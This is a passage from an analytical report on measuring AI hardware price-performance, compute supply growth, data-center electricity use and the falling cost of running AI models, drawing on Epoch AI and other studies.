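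Almost all of the growth comes from buyers moving to newer chips. The H100 and H200's share of spending fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 1% at the end of 2025, while the share of the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose from zero to 79%. That shift accounts for the faster growth in price-performance, which had grown only 6% a year until mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the GB300 is 37 times more cost-effective than Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is again 49% a year over nine years. This compares only one pair of chips, but it suggests that the slow and fast periods belong to the same long-run trend.

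### How the choice of speed and price changes the answer

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by bits should give the same performance in any format. The B300, the GPU in the GB300, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers, a ratio of 3.1 instead of 2. Its performance by this measure is therefore about 1.5 times as high when calculated from the 4-bit speed as from the 8-bit speed.

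Epoch AI's price-performance figure for the GB300, 2.33 times the H100's, seems to use the chip's 4-bit speed, while its sales data use 8-bit speed. The sales data count the B200 and B300 as 2.53 H100s each and price them at $37,000 and $43,000. With the H100 at $26,000, the GB300's 8-bit price-performance is 2.53 × 26,000 / 43,000 = 1.53 times the H100's, below the older GB200's 1.78. Repeating the twelve-quarter fit with only the GB300's value changed to 1.53 lowers the estimated growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

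Mixing formats can distort a trend much more than this. The 2024 version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or about 138% a year. It compares 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit speed in 2024, and the 2024 figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when half of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Developers can't keep shortening numbers that are already only 4 bits long, so the 138% is a bad guide to the future.

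Peak speed also doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips, which matter a lot when a model serves users. Epoch AI built an index of how many requests a chip could handle at once in agentic work, with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored and about 1,000 new tokens per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the results, says the total capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6× by this index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6× by peak 8-bit speed.

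By the same index, a GB300 does 8 times the work of an H200. At the prices above, that would be 4.8 times as much work per dollar, compared with 1.5 times based on 8-bit speed. But the index is calculated, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput. If the H200 reaches its full calculated throughput, the GB300's advantage per dollar falls to about 2.4 times.

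Epoch AI also measures chip prices inconsistently. For Nvidia's chips it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes Google's TPU v6e look 5.9 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100. If Google charged outside buyers twice its own cost, the TPU v6e would be 2.9 times as cost-effective. So far, the inconsistency hardly affects average cost-effectiveness, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Doubling their prices would lower that quarter's average by about 5%.

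The effect will grow if these chips gain market share. Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay. The measured price-performance of TPUs will then drop even though the chips haven't changed.

Export rules also affect the average. Nvidia made the H20, a slower chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. It has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for 10% of spending in 2024. It nearly disappeared in 2025, which raised the average. The average price-performance of chips bought rose 91% from 2024 to 2025 with the H20 included, and 82% without it. Excluding the H20 is probably better for measuring technical progress, while including it is better for measuring what buyers worldwide got for their money.

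### Growth in the supply of computing power

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had been growing 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It measured capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed, and fitted one log-linear trend to quarterly sales. The interval therefore assumes that the growth rate was constant. The two annual rates that Epoch AI published in October, 6× for 2023 and 2.5× since 2024, are both outside it.

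The change was already visible in the January data. The table below adds up the sales of Nvidia and Google chips:

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold (thousands) | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q2 | 245 | 3.4 |
| 2023 Q3 | 394 | 5.3 |
| 2023 Q4 | 534 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Q1 | 693 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Q2 | 824 | 3.4 |
| 2024 Q3 | 1,015 | 2.6 |
| 2024 Q4 | 1,521 | 2.9 |
| 2025 Q1 | 2,139 | 3.1 |
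| 2025 Q2 | 2,523 | 3.1 |
| 2025 Q3 | 3,169 | 3.1 |

(The table leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei because Epoch AI's data on them only begin in 2024. Adding them would raise the first quarter of 2024 by a third, which would look like growth. The quarters are also slightly blurred, because Epoch AI spreads some companies' fiscal quarters evenly over calendar quarters.)

A single trend line could hide the change because growth was slower both before and after the surge. Nvidia's sales of computing power rose only 8% from the second to the fourth quarter of 2022, just before the H100 began selling in large numbers. A line fitted to the slow start, the surge and the moderate growth that followed has a slope between the slowest and fastest rates. For Nvidia and Google together, a line fitted to the fourteen complete quarters starting with the second quarter of 2022 gives growth of 3.6× a year.

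This line explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of sales, but almost any series that grows 40-fold in three years will get a similar score. The line's errors are more informative. Sales were 28% below the line in the first quarter of 2023, 30% above it two quarters later, and 17% below it by the third quarter of 2025. This pattern indicates slowing growth, so extending the line overstates future supply. Over three years, growth of 3.3× a year compounds to 36×, while growth of 2.5× a year compounds to 16×.

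Growth in chip sales is also easy to confuse with growth in the total stock of chips. Epoch AI fitted its January trend to quarterly sales but described it as growth in total capacity. The stock can grow faster or slower than sales for years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7× over the year before. An older Epoch AI series has Nvidia's total stock growing 2.3× a year since 2019. That figure and the 3.3× for sales cover different quantities, companies and years, so the difference between them does not show a speedup.

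### Signs of a further slowdown

Quarterly sales are too uneven for a few weak quarters to prove much, so it isn't surprising that the further slowdown Epoch AI looked for since 2024 isn't statistically significant. Growth of 2.5× a year averages 26% per quarter. In the table above, sales rose 19% in the second quarter of 2024, 50% in the fourth quarter as Blackwell arrived, and 18% in the second quarter of 2025. That last rise is equivalent to only 1.9× a year, but growth picked up again in the following quarter.

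The wait for Rubin could also explain some weakness, since Nvidia's accounts contained no Rubin sales up to July 2026. Sales of an old generation often flatten while buyers wait for the new one, so a slowdown measured then may be temporary. It would be hard to distinguish from a lasting one until sales of the new chips appear in the accounts.

Google's chips follow a different schedule. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose about 65%, and a shift to more powerful models accounted for the rest. To stay on the trend of 2.5× a year from the third quarter of 2025, total sales would have had to grow by about 2 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and the increase in TPUs alone would have supplied half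 of that. This comparison is rough because it mixes data from January and November, but it is evidence against a general slowdown. Epoch AI still listed the trend as 2.5× a year on its dashboard in November.

Growth in the computing power sold equals growth in spending times growth in price-performance. Adding up the quarters in the price-performance data from Epoch AI gives:

| Annual growth | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
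|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips (2025 dollars) | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Price-performance | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed reduces the last figure to 2.7×, which matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents. Growth in chip spending slowed sharply, but the switch to Blackwell hid much of the effect on supply. If spending kept growing 1.6× a year but price-performance improved only 6% a year, as it did in 2023 and early 2024, supply would grow only about 1.7× a year.

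The size of the next improvement therefore matters. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the step from the GB300 to Rubin's VR200 is about 2.2× on Epoch AI's inference index, compared with 8× from the H200 to the GB300. A smaller gain from Rubin would slow the growth of inference capacity unless spending made up the difference. Growth may already be slowing. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total stock grew 4.6×. When sales grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate has to fall.

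### Rental rates and memory prices

Developers that rent their chips may not benefit from better purchase price-performance. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that an H100 is worth more than it was three years earlier. Between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and the average price-performance of new chips rose about 2.5×. An old chip can still gain value in those conditions if users will pay more for what it produces and new chips are in short supply.

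Suppose the rent for an H100 rises from $2.00 to $2.40 an hour in a year when new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar. A developer renting H100s pays 20% more for the same computation, while one buying new chips pays 33% less. A cost series that switches from purchase prices to rental prices partway through could therefore show a break caused only by the switch.

Patel's claim also conflicts with the usual way of calculating amortized cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses a depreciation rate of about 28% a year, which leaves a chip with only 38% of its value after three years. If an H100 has gained value instead, this method overstates depreciation in those years and leaves out what the owner could have earned by renting the chip out. But the claim is one analyst's judgement, and a single chip model in a tight market doesn't show that AI chips have stopped depreciating.

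The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, puts the rent for a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the upfront cost at $38 billion, so the rent would cover it in about three to four years, not counting electricity and other running costs. Tracking the ratio of rent to upfront cost would show whether rents were rising relative to construction costs, which purchase prices alone can't show.

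Memory could push costs in the same direction. Patel names it as one of the three main bottlenecks, along with logic chips and electrical power, and predicts an "enormous" crunch. Even before any shortage, memory was improving much more slowly than speed. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, a dollar spent on an Nvidia GPU at launch bought about 9% more memory and 8% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the processor) each year, but 41% more 16-bit speed. Price-performance based on peak speed therefore overstates the gains for work that depends mainly on memory, such as serving a model with a long text in its context.

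A rise in memory prices wouldn't necessarily appear in Epoch AI's price-performance series either. The series gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period, adjusted only for inflation. If more expensive memory added $5,000 to the price of a $43,000 GB300, its performance per dollar would fall by 10%, but the series wouldn't change until someone revised the price. The series also ends in 2025, so it couldn't show a price rise in 2026. Anyone using it to convert a 2026 budget into computing power would first need to check what buyers now pay for the same chips.

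## Measuring the electricity used in training and serving

Most estimates of AI's electricity use start from a chip's rated power, the maximum its maker expects it to draw under sustained load. To estimate an electricity bill from this figure, an analyst has to add the power of everything else in the building, then replace the maximum with what the equipment actually draws.

### From the chip to the building

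Epoch AI calculates the additions for Nvidia's GB200 systems from their specifications. For every 1,000 watts of GPUs, a data center at peak operation needs about 2,440 watts:

| What the figure covers | Multiplier | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | | 1,000 |
| Servers (adds ordinary processors and the links between chips) | 1.53 | 1,530 |
| All computing equipment (adds network switches and management machines) | 1.14 | 1,744 |
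| Whole facility (adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses) | 1.40 | 2,442 |

The GPUs therefore account for only 41% of the power. The last multiplier is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is for peak load and is the average of two sources' values, 1.44 and 1.35. Yearly averages can be much lower. For example, Alphabet reported 1.1 for 2023. Using 1.1 instead of 1.4 lowers an estimate of facility power by 21%. The peak PUE is the right figure for sizing a grid connection, and the yearly average for estimating energy use.

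Announcements of a "100-megawatt data center" often don't specify whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility. Switching from one measure to the other partway through a data series can create a jump of up to 40%, which equals about six months of growth if the series doubles every year.

### What H100 servers really draw

The best public check on rated power is *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which uses 116,646 readings from nine training workloads on eight-H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts each. Some readings were taken every five minutes on a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The rest came from a cloud company's benchmark results and were taken about every two seconds on up to 64 servers at once.

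No workload averaged more than 76% of rated power. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts, for a language model with 13 billion parameters on one server. A GPT-3-sized model on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. The lowest training average was 4.6 kilowatts, for an image classifier that kept its GPUs only 36% busy. An idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts, and even a stress test that pushed the GPUs and CPUs to their maximum drew only 8.4 kilowatts.

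Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula for average power. For language models, with L as the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP each server performs per training step, it is:

kilowatts per server = 1.86 + 6.89 × L / (5.11 + L)

The GPT-3-sized run has L ≈ 17, so the formula gives 7.15 kilowatts, 7% below the measured value. Ten times as much computation per step would add only 0.07 kilowatts, so the formula gives 7 to 7.5 kilowatts for almost any large language model.

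The formula's energy estimates were off by 11% on average across the workloads, and by 5% on four workloads that were not used to fit it. Multiplying the server's rated power by the running time gave estimates that were off by 37%, always too high for these servers. Using only the rated power of the eight GPUs gave estimates that were off by 27%, generally too low.

These results support the assumption in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that servers draw 75% of their rated power, though 75% is near the top of the measured range. The measurements cover one type of server and short runs on at most 512 GPUs. Frontier runs use tens of thousands, and newer liquid-cooled systems may behave differently.

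### One run in megawatts, gigawatt-hours and dollars

Newkirk and colleagues apply their formula to a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days. They use a PUE of 1.1 and add another 10% for power conversion losses. The table also uses an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Step | From rated power | From expected draw |
|---|---|---|
| Power per server | 10.2 kW | 7.3 kW |
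| 2,500 servers | 25.5 MW | 18.3 MW |
| Whole facility (× 1.1 × 1.1) | 30.9 MW | 22.1 MW |
| Energy over 2,160 hours | 67 GWh | 48 GWh |
| Electricity cost | $5.3 million | $3.8 million |

(The paper's own totals, 68 and 49 gigawatt-hours, are slightly higher than its inputs imply. PUE normally includes conversion losses already, so the extra 10% may count some of them twice. Without it, the run would use 43 gigawatt-hours.)

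At 35% utilization, this run would perform about 5.4×10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training. If the H100s were new and cost $26,000 each, the amortized hardware cost would be about $84 million, so electricity would make up 4% of the total. That share rises as chips lose value, and would be 7% with chips as old as BLOOM's were when its training began. Scaled up to Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, the run would use about 440 gigawatt-hours of electricity costing $35 million, also 7% of that model's estimated cost of $500 million.

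Using rated power instead of expected draw changes the electricity estimate by 40% but the total cost by less than 2%. The distinction therefore matters little to an analyst tracking dollars, but it matters to a utility. According to the paper, a Virginia utility employee said the biggest headache in working with AI training sites was not knowing how much electricity a facility would actually consume.

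### How fast efficiency has improved

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures efficiency as 16-bit speed per watt of rated power. At 40% growth a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. The H100 performs up to 1.4×10^12 FLOP per second per watt.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find faster growth, 55% a year, for the best Nvidia data center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Their series includes a roughly tenfold jump when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic in 2017. Nvidia can't repeat that step, so 55% is probably too high for a forecast.

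Recent chips give a lower figure. The B300 has a rated power of 1,100 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and 2.53 times the 8-bit speed. Speed per watt therefore rose 1.6 times in three years, or 17% a year. Using the B300's 4-bit speed, and adjusting for the shorter numbers, gives about 31% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but neither calculation suggests that efficiency is improving faster than before.

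Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose about 43% a year. Rounding in the two doubling times alone means the increase could be anywhere from 26% to 63%.

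### How fast power has grown

From 2019 to 2025, the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.0× a year. By March 2025, the largest of them, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. The computing speed of these systems grew 2.5× a year, so their speed per watt improved by about 25% a year, less than the 40% for leading chips. The largest clusters probably don't always use the most efficient chips available.

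Most of the growth in power use came from adding chips. Epoch AI finds that power per GPU has risen only a few percent a year, although Del Sozzo and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% for the most powerful models.

The power drawn by a frontier training run has grown by about 2.0× a year and the length of a run by about 1.4× a year, so the energy used per run has grown by about 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8× a year.

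The same rates can be used to check the growth of training compute. Each year, power grows 2.0×, efficiency 1.4× and the length of training runs 1.4×. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of 3.9× a year, while Epoch AI estimates 5×. Part of the gap may come from the switch to shorter number formats, which the 16-bit efficiency figure doesn't count, and part from differences in the samples. A gap this size is normal when the factors come from separate studies, so it isn't evidence of a break.

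### The largest data centers in 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to computing equipment at each site. In November 2026, the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Elsewhere, it infers the power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The top two sites differ by only 10%, so the order of the ranking is uncertain.

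Ranking by computing capacity also changes the leader to Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On these estimates, Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle, so it must get at least 10% more computation from each watt.

Plans for 2028 fall short of the recent trend. The largest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by then. Because a site takes two years to build, most sites that could set the record in mid-2028 should already be under construction. This is a reason to expect slower growth in the largest single site, although owners may still enlarge their plans, and Epoch AI may have missed some projects. The shortfall is only weak evidence about total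 capacity, because developers can build more sites instead of bigger ones.

### Totals for countries and the world

Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts of power capacity, which it calculated by multiplying their total rated power by 2.5 to account for overhead. Epoch AI says the 99 AI data centers it tracks typically consume 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. At that rate, 30 gigawatts of capacity would use 160 to 210 terawatt-hours a year.

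For comparison, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all data centers in the United States, including those that do no AI work, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The report, an update of a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiplies the number of installed servers of each type by an estimate of their average power draw. Its figures for past years are slightly lower than those in the 2024 report, mainly because of lower counts of GPU shipments and new assumptions about servers used for inference. Joining the old series to the new one would therefore create a small, false drop in electricity use.

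Smith and colleagues forecast 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. That implies growth of about 23% a year, far below the doubling of power at the frontier, because the total includes a large, slowly growing base of ordinary servers. The forecast depends most on the assumed utilization of inference servers. Raising it from 20% to 30%, and their idle power from 20% to 30% of rated power, adds 133 terawatt-hours.

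Extending the frontier trend gives a much higher estimate. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that US AI data centers could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if growth continues. Running at 60 to 80% of capacity, they would use 530 to 700 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Smith and colleagues expect for all US data centers. The two forecasts are very unlikely to both be right, and the one based on expected equipment shipments seems safer than one that assumes demand will keep doubling.

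Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, finds that US estimates of past electricity use from Lawrence Berkeley, the International Energy Agency and the research institute EPRI now broadly agree, after years of disagreement.

### Energy per prompt

A company that serves a model can meter its servers for a day, add the facility's overhead and divide by the number of prompts. Outsiders have to work from the computation instead. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot's response at roughly 10^14 FLOP. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would take about one second to do that much arithmetic. The energy per response then depends on what the analyst includes:

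| What the figure covers | Watt-hours per response |
|---|---|
| The chip, at rated power | 0.20 |
| Its share of the server, at 7.3 kilowatts | 0.26 |
| The same, plus idle servers | 0.54 |
| The same, plus cooling and losses (PUE of 1.2) | 0.65 |

The third row assumes that servers are busy a fifth of the time and draw 20% of rated power when idle, which is one way to read Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030. The 10% utilization is a guess, and doubling it would halve every row. But the choice of boundary alone changes the result by more than a factor of three. If one study counts only the chips and a later one counts the whole facility, energy per prompt will seem to have risen even if the company's servers have become twice as efficient.

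Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Unlike the table, that figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which depends on how many responses the model produces. Spreading the 48-gigawatt-hour run over a billion responses a day for 500 days adds about 0.1 watt-hours to each. If the final run used only a tenth of all development energy, the same share that final training runs had of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, development would add about 1 watt-hour per response, more than generating the response uses.

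Agents use substantially more energy than chat, but published estimates are scarce. The 1,200-fold gap in tokens between agentic coding and chat is a poor substitute for them, because a provider can store much of the processing of earlier text and reuse it. Server time is a better starting point. If a server drawing 7 kilowatts works on 50 agent tasks at once and each takes half an hour, each task uses 70 watt-hours, or 84 with cooling and losses. If the server could handle only ten tasks at once, each would use 420 watt-hours, including cooling and losses, so an estimate for agents needs to state how many tasks share a server.

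A few long tasks can also dominate total energy use without changing the median per request. If 99 of 100 requests use 0.6 watt-hours and one uses 60, the median is still 0.6 but the mean is about 1.2. Total energy is the number of requests multiplied by the mean, not the median.

That multiplication also shows how total electricity use can rise while each prompt uses less. By Ostrovsky's figures, ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026, or roughly 2.7× a year. At that growth rate, if chips became 40% more efficient each year and nothing else changed, the energy per prompt would fall by 29% a year, but the total would still grow 1.9× a year. In practice, larger models and longer answers offset some of the savings.

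### Why electricity can limit growth

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data center that draws one gigawatt all year pays about $700 million for electricity, a small fraction of the estimated $10 billion to $13 billion a year that much computing capacity rents for. An owner could pay three times the normal price for electricity, an extra $1.4 billion a year, and still be far better off than if the site opened a year late, so developers will pay for nearly any power source that is available soon. Ostrovsky describes companies turning to on-site gas generation because they couldn't get grid connections quickly enough. xAI brought 140 megawatts online this way in 122 days.

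Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, and new lines and power plants take years to build. If data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could free up 76 gigawatts for them, according to Ostrovsky. That cut is the same as switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Training makes such cuts harder because it needs steady power for months. It also causes sudden changes in load, since thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that the power draw of a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds.

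Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7. Developers could spread a run over several connected sites, and Ostrovsky thinks US supply will probably keep up with demand. Mytton considers it an open question whether chips, sites or grid connections will be the constraint. If power did limit a site, its computing capacity could grow only as fast as its chips became more efficient, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.4× a year over the long run. The record capacity for a single site has been growing 3.3× a year.

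## Measuring the cost of running a model

Electricity is a small part of what providers spend on serving a model, and their customers pay for tokens, not watt-hours. "The cost of running a model" can mean the list price of a token, the price of a token at a fixed level of capability, the cost of completing a benchmark or a task, or the provider's own cost. Estimates of the yearly change range from a 900-fold fall to an 18-fold rise, mostly because they measure different things:

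| What the estimate follows | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | *The Price of Intelligence* | January 2025 to August 2026 | falls 9% |
| Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | *The Price of Intelligence* | January 2025 to August 2026 | falls about 2× |
| Lowest price per token at a fixed score | Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | falls 9× to 900× |
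| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | falls 5× to 10× |
| Cost of a benchmark run with record-setting models | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | rises 3× to 18× |

Providers don't publish their own cost per token, so outsiders have to infer its trend.

### List prices

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Many charge much less for cached input, text they have already processed for an earlier request and stored. According to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2.00 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10.00 for output, plus $2.50 for each million tokens written to the cache.

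To get a single price, researchers usually average three parts input and one part output, which gives $4.00 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol. This is far too high for agents, which reread the same text at every step. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, 90% of the tokens in low-effort runs were cached input and less than 4% were output. With that mix, a million GPT-6 Sol tokens would cost about $0.67, a sixth of the blended price. If OpenAI made cached input free, the agent's bill would drop by 27%, but the blended price wouldn't change.

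*The Price of Intelligence* collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. It followed each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software. Measured this way, prices fell only 0.10 log points a year from January 2025, or 9%. (A fall of x log points multiplies a price by e^−x.) The measured fall is small because most improvement comes from new models launched at the same prices as older ones, and the method compares each model only with itself.

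Prices have also fallen slowly for a buyer who always chooses the most expensive model. GPT-4 had a blended price of $37.50 when it came out in March 2023. In October 2026, the highest prices in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that work with data, were $10 for input and $50 for output. If both prices belong to the same model, its blended price is $20, and the price of the most expensive model has fallen by only about 16% a year.

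What customers pay has probably fallen faster than list prices, because discounts for caching, non-urgent requests and long commitments have widened the gap between the two. The list price can also be ambiguous. *The Price of Intelligence* found three prices for one newly launched model: the developer's discounted launch price, a different price on a site that records developers' prices, and a third from companies hosting the model. A price series should use one sales channel throughout, because a change of channel could look like a break.

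### The cheapest token at a fixed score

Epoch AI measures how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score to match, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.
2. Go through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reaches the score and costs less per token than every earlier model that did.
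3. Fit a log-linear trend to the prices of the models kept, provided there are at least four.

For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, this leaves six models. The price of a million tokens fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $15.00 in November, then to $6.00 in February 2024, $0.50 in March, $0.13 in May and $0.12 in December. The fitted trend is a 40-fold fall per year, while the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year. Almost all of the fall happened in the first 14 months, so neither rate describes the rest of 2024 well.

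Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×, across six benchmarks and many score thresholds. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025. The median rose to 200× when only data from January 2024 onward was used. Epoch AI interpreted this as a recent acceleration but warned that the fastest falls might not last.

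The 900× figure comes from four models released over seven months of 2024. The price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 for GPT-4o itself in May to $6.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, $2.19 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September and $0.12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 in December. Without Phi 4, the price fell by about 30× a year. Phi 4 scored exactly 53%, and scores on this benchmark have a standard error of around 3 percentage points, so its true accuracy may be lower than GPT-4o's.

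The record low price also tends to fall as more models come out, even if typical prices stay the same. If prices for models of equal capability vary with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, increasing the number on sale from one to ten lowers the expected lowest price about sixfold. A buyer who can use the cheapest model saves that much, but the drop isn't evidence that models in general have become cheaper to run.

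The method adds a point only when the price reaches a new low, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a break. If prices stop falling, the series ends and the fitted slope stays as steep as before. An analyst should therefore also record the lowest available price every month, even if it hasn't changed.

Epoch AI left reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, out of its price trends because their price per token understates what an answer costs. For the remaining models, it found that the total cost of running a benchmark had mostly fallen as fast as the token price. In the trend with the largest gap, out of six, the total cost fell 200× a year and the token price fell 400×. But an analyst can't simply extend the series to 2026, when most leading models are reasoning models.

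### A price index for the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* also estimates how prices have changed across all models on sale, not just the cheapest. It combines scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, then fits this equation to several months of prices at a time:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how prices change for models of equal capability. The paper finds that these prices fell by 0.73 log points a year from January 2025 to August 2026, or roughly by half each year. That estimate comes from fitting 13 months of data at a time. Fitting 7, 13 or 25 months at a time gives falls of 0.41 to 0.77 log points a year.

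The 0.73 figure depends heavily on old benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks the paper could test, six gave different results for models from different years with the same estimated capability, possibly because the questions had leaked into newer models' training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it reduced the estimated fall from 0.73 to 0.24 log points a year.

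The equation uses the distances between models, so the index can change even when the ranking barely changes. The old benchmarks account for much of the measured distance between generations. If that distance shrinks, a new model sold at the old price counts as a smaller improvement, and the index falls less. Anyone building such an index should recalculate it without each suspect benchmark rather than rely on the ranking staying the same.

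### The cost of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues measure the total cost of running a benchmark. They multiply the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged on a given date, and add a new data point whenever the price changes. For GPQA Diamond, this gives 138 points from 93 models. They regress the logarithm of cost on the benchmark score and the date, so the coefficient on the date measures how cost changes over time at a fixed score.

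The paper's main estimate, a fall of 5× to 10× a year, uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Including every model makes the fall smaller by almost a factor of two. The paper suggests that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed.

These falls are much slower than Epoch AI's median of 50×, and Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons. They count the cost of the whole run, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use. Their data begin after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and each of their trends is based on almost ten times as many models. The early period is the least convincing reason, since Epoch AI found faster falls after January 2024 than before. Token counts probably matter mainly for reasoning models, because for other models the total cost had fallen about as fast as the token price.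 The small number of models behind each of Epoch AI's trends is therefore a likely cause of much of the difference.

The rate at which prices fall also varies by performance level. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7× a year in the lowest. A single figure for the fall in AI prices therefore depends on which tasks a buyer needs done.

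Some of the improvement in scores came from spending more on each run. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores grew about half as fast at a constant cost per run as they did overall. Extra spending accounted for much less of the progress on competition mathematics and programming. The researchers suggest that those tests gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference.

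The cost of a run also depends on how the evaluator sets up the agent. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. The choice of model had a far larger effect. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with the Chinese model GLM. GLM's true cost may be even lower, because the study applied cache discounts to OpenAI's models but had no record of cache use for GLM.

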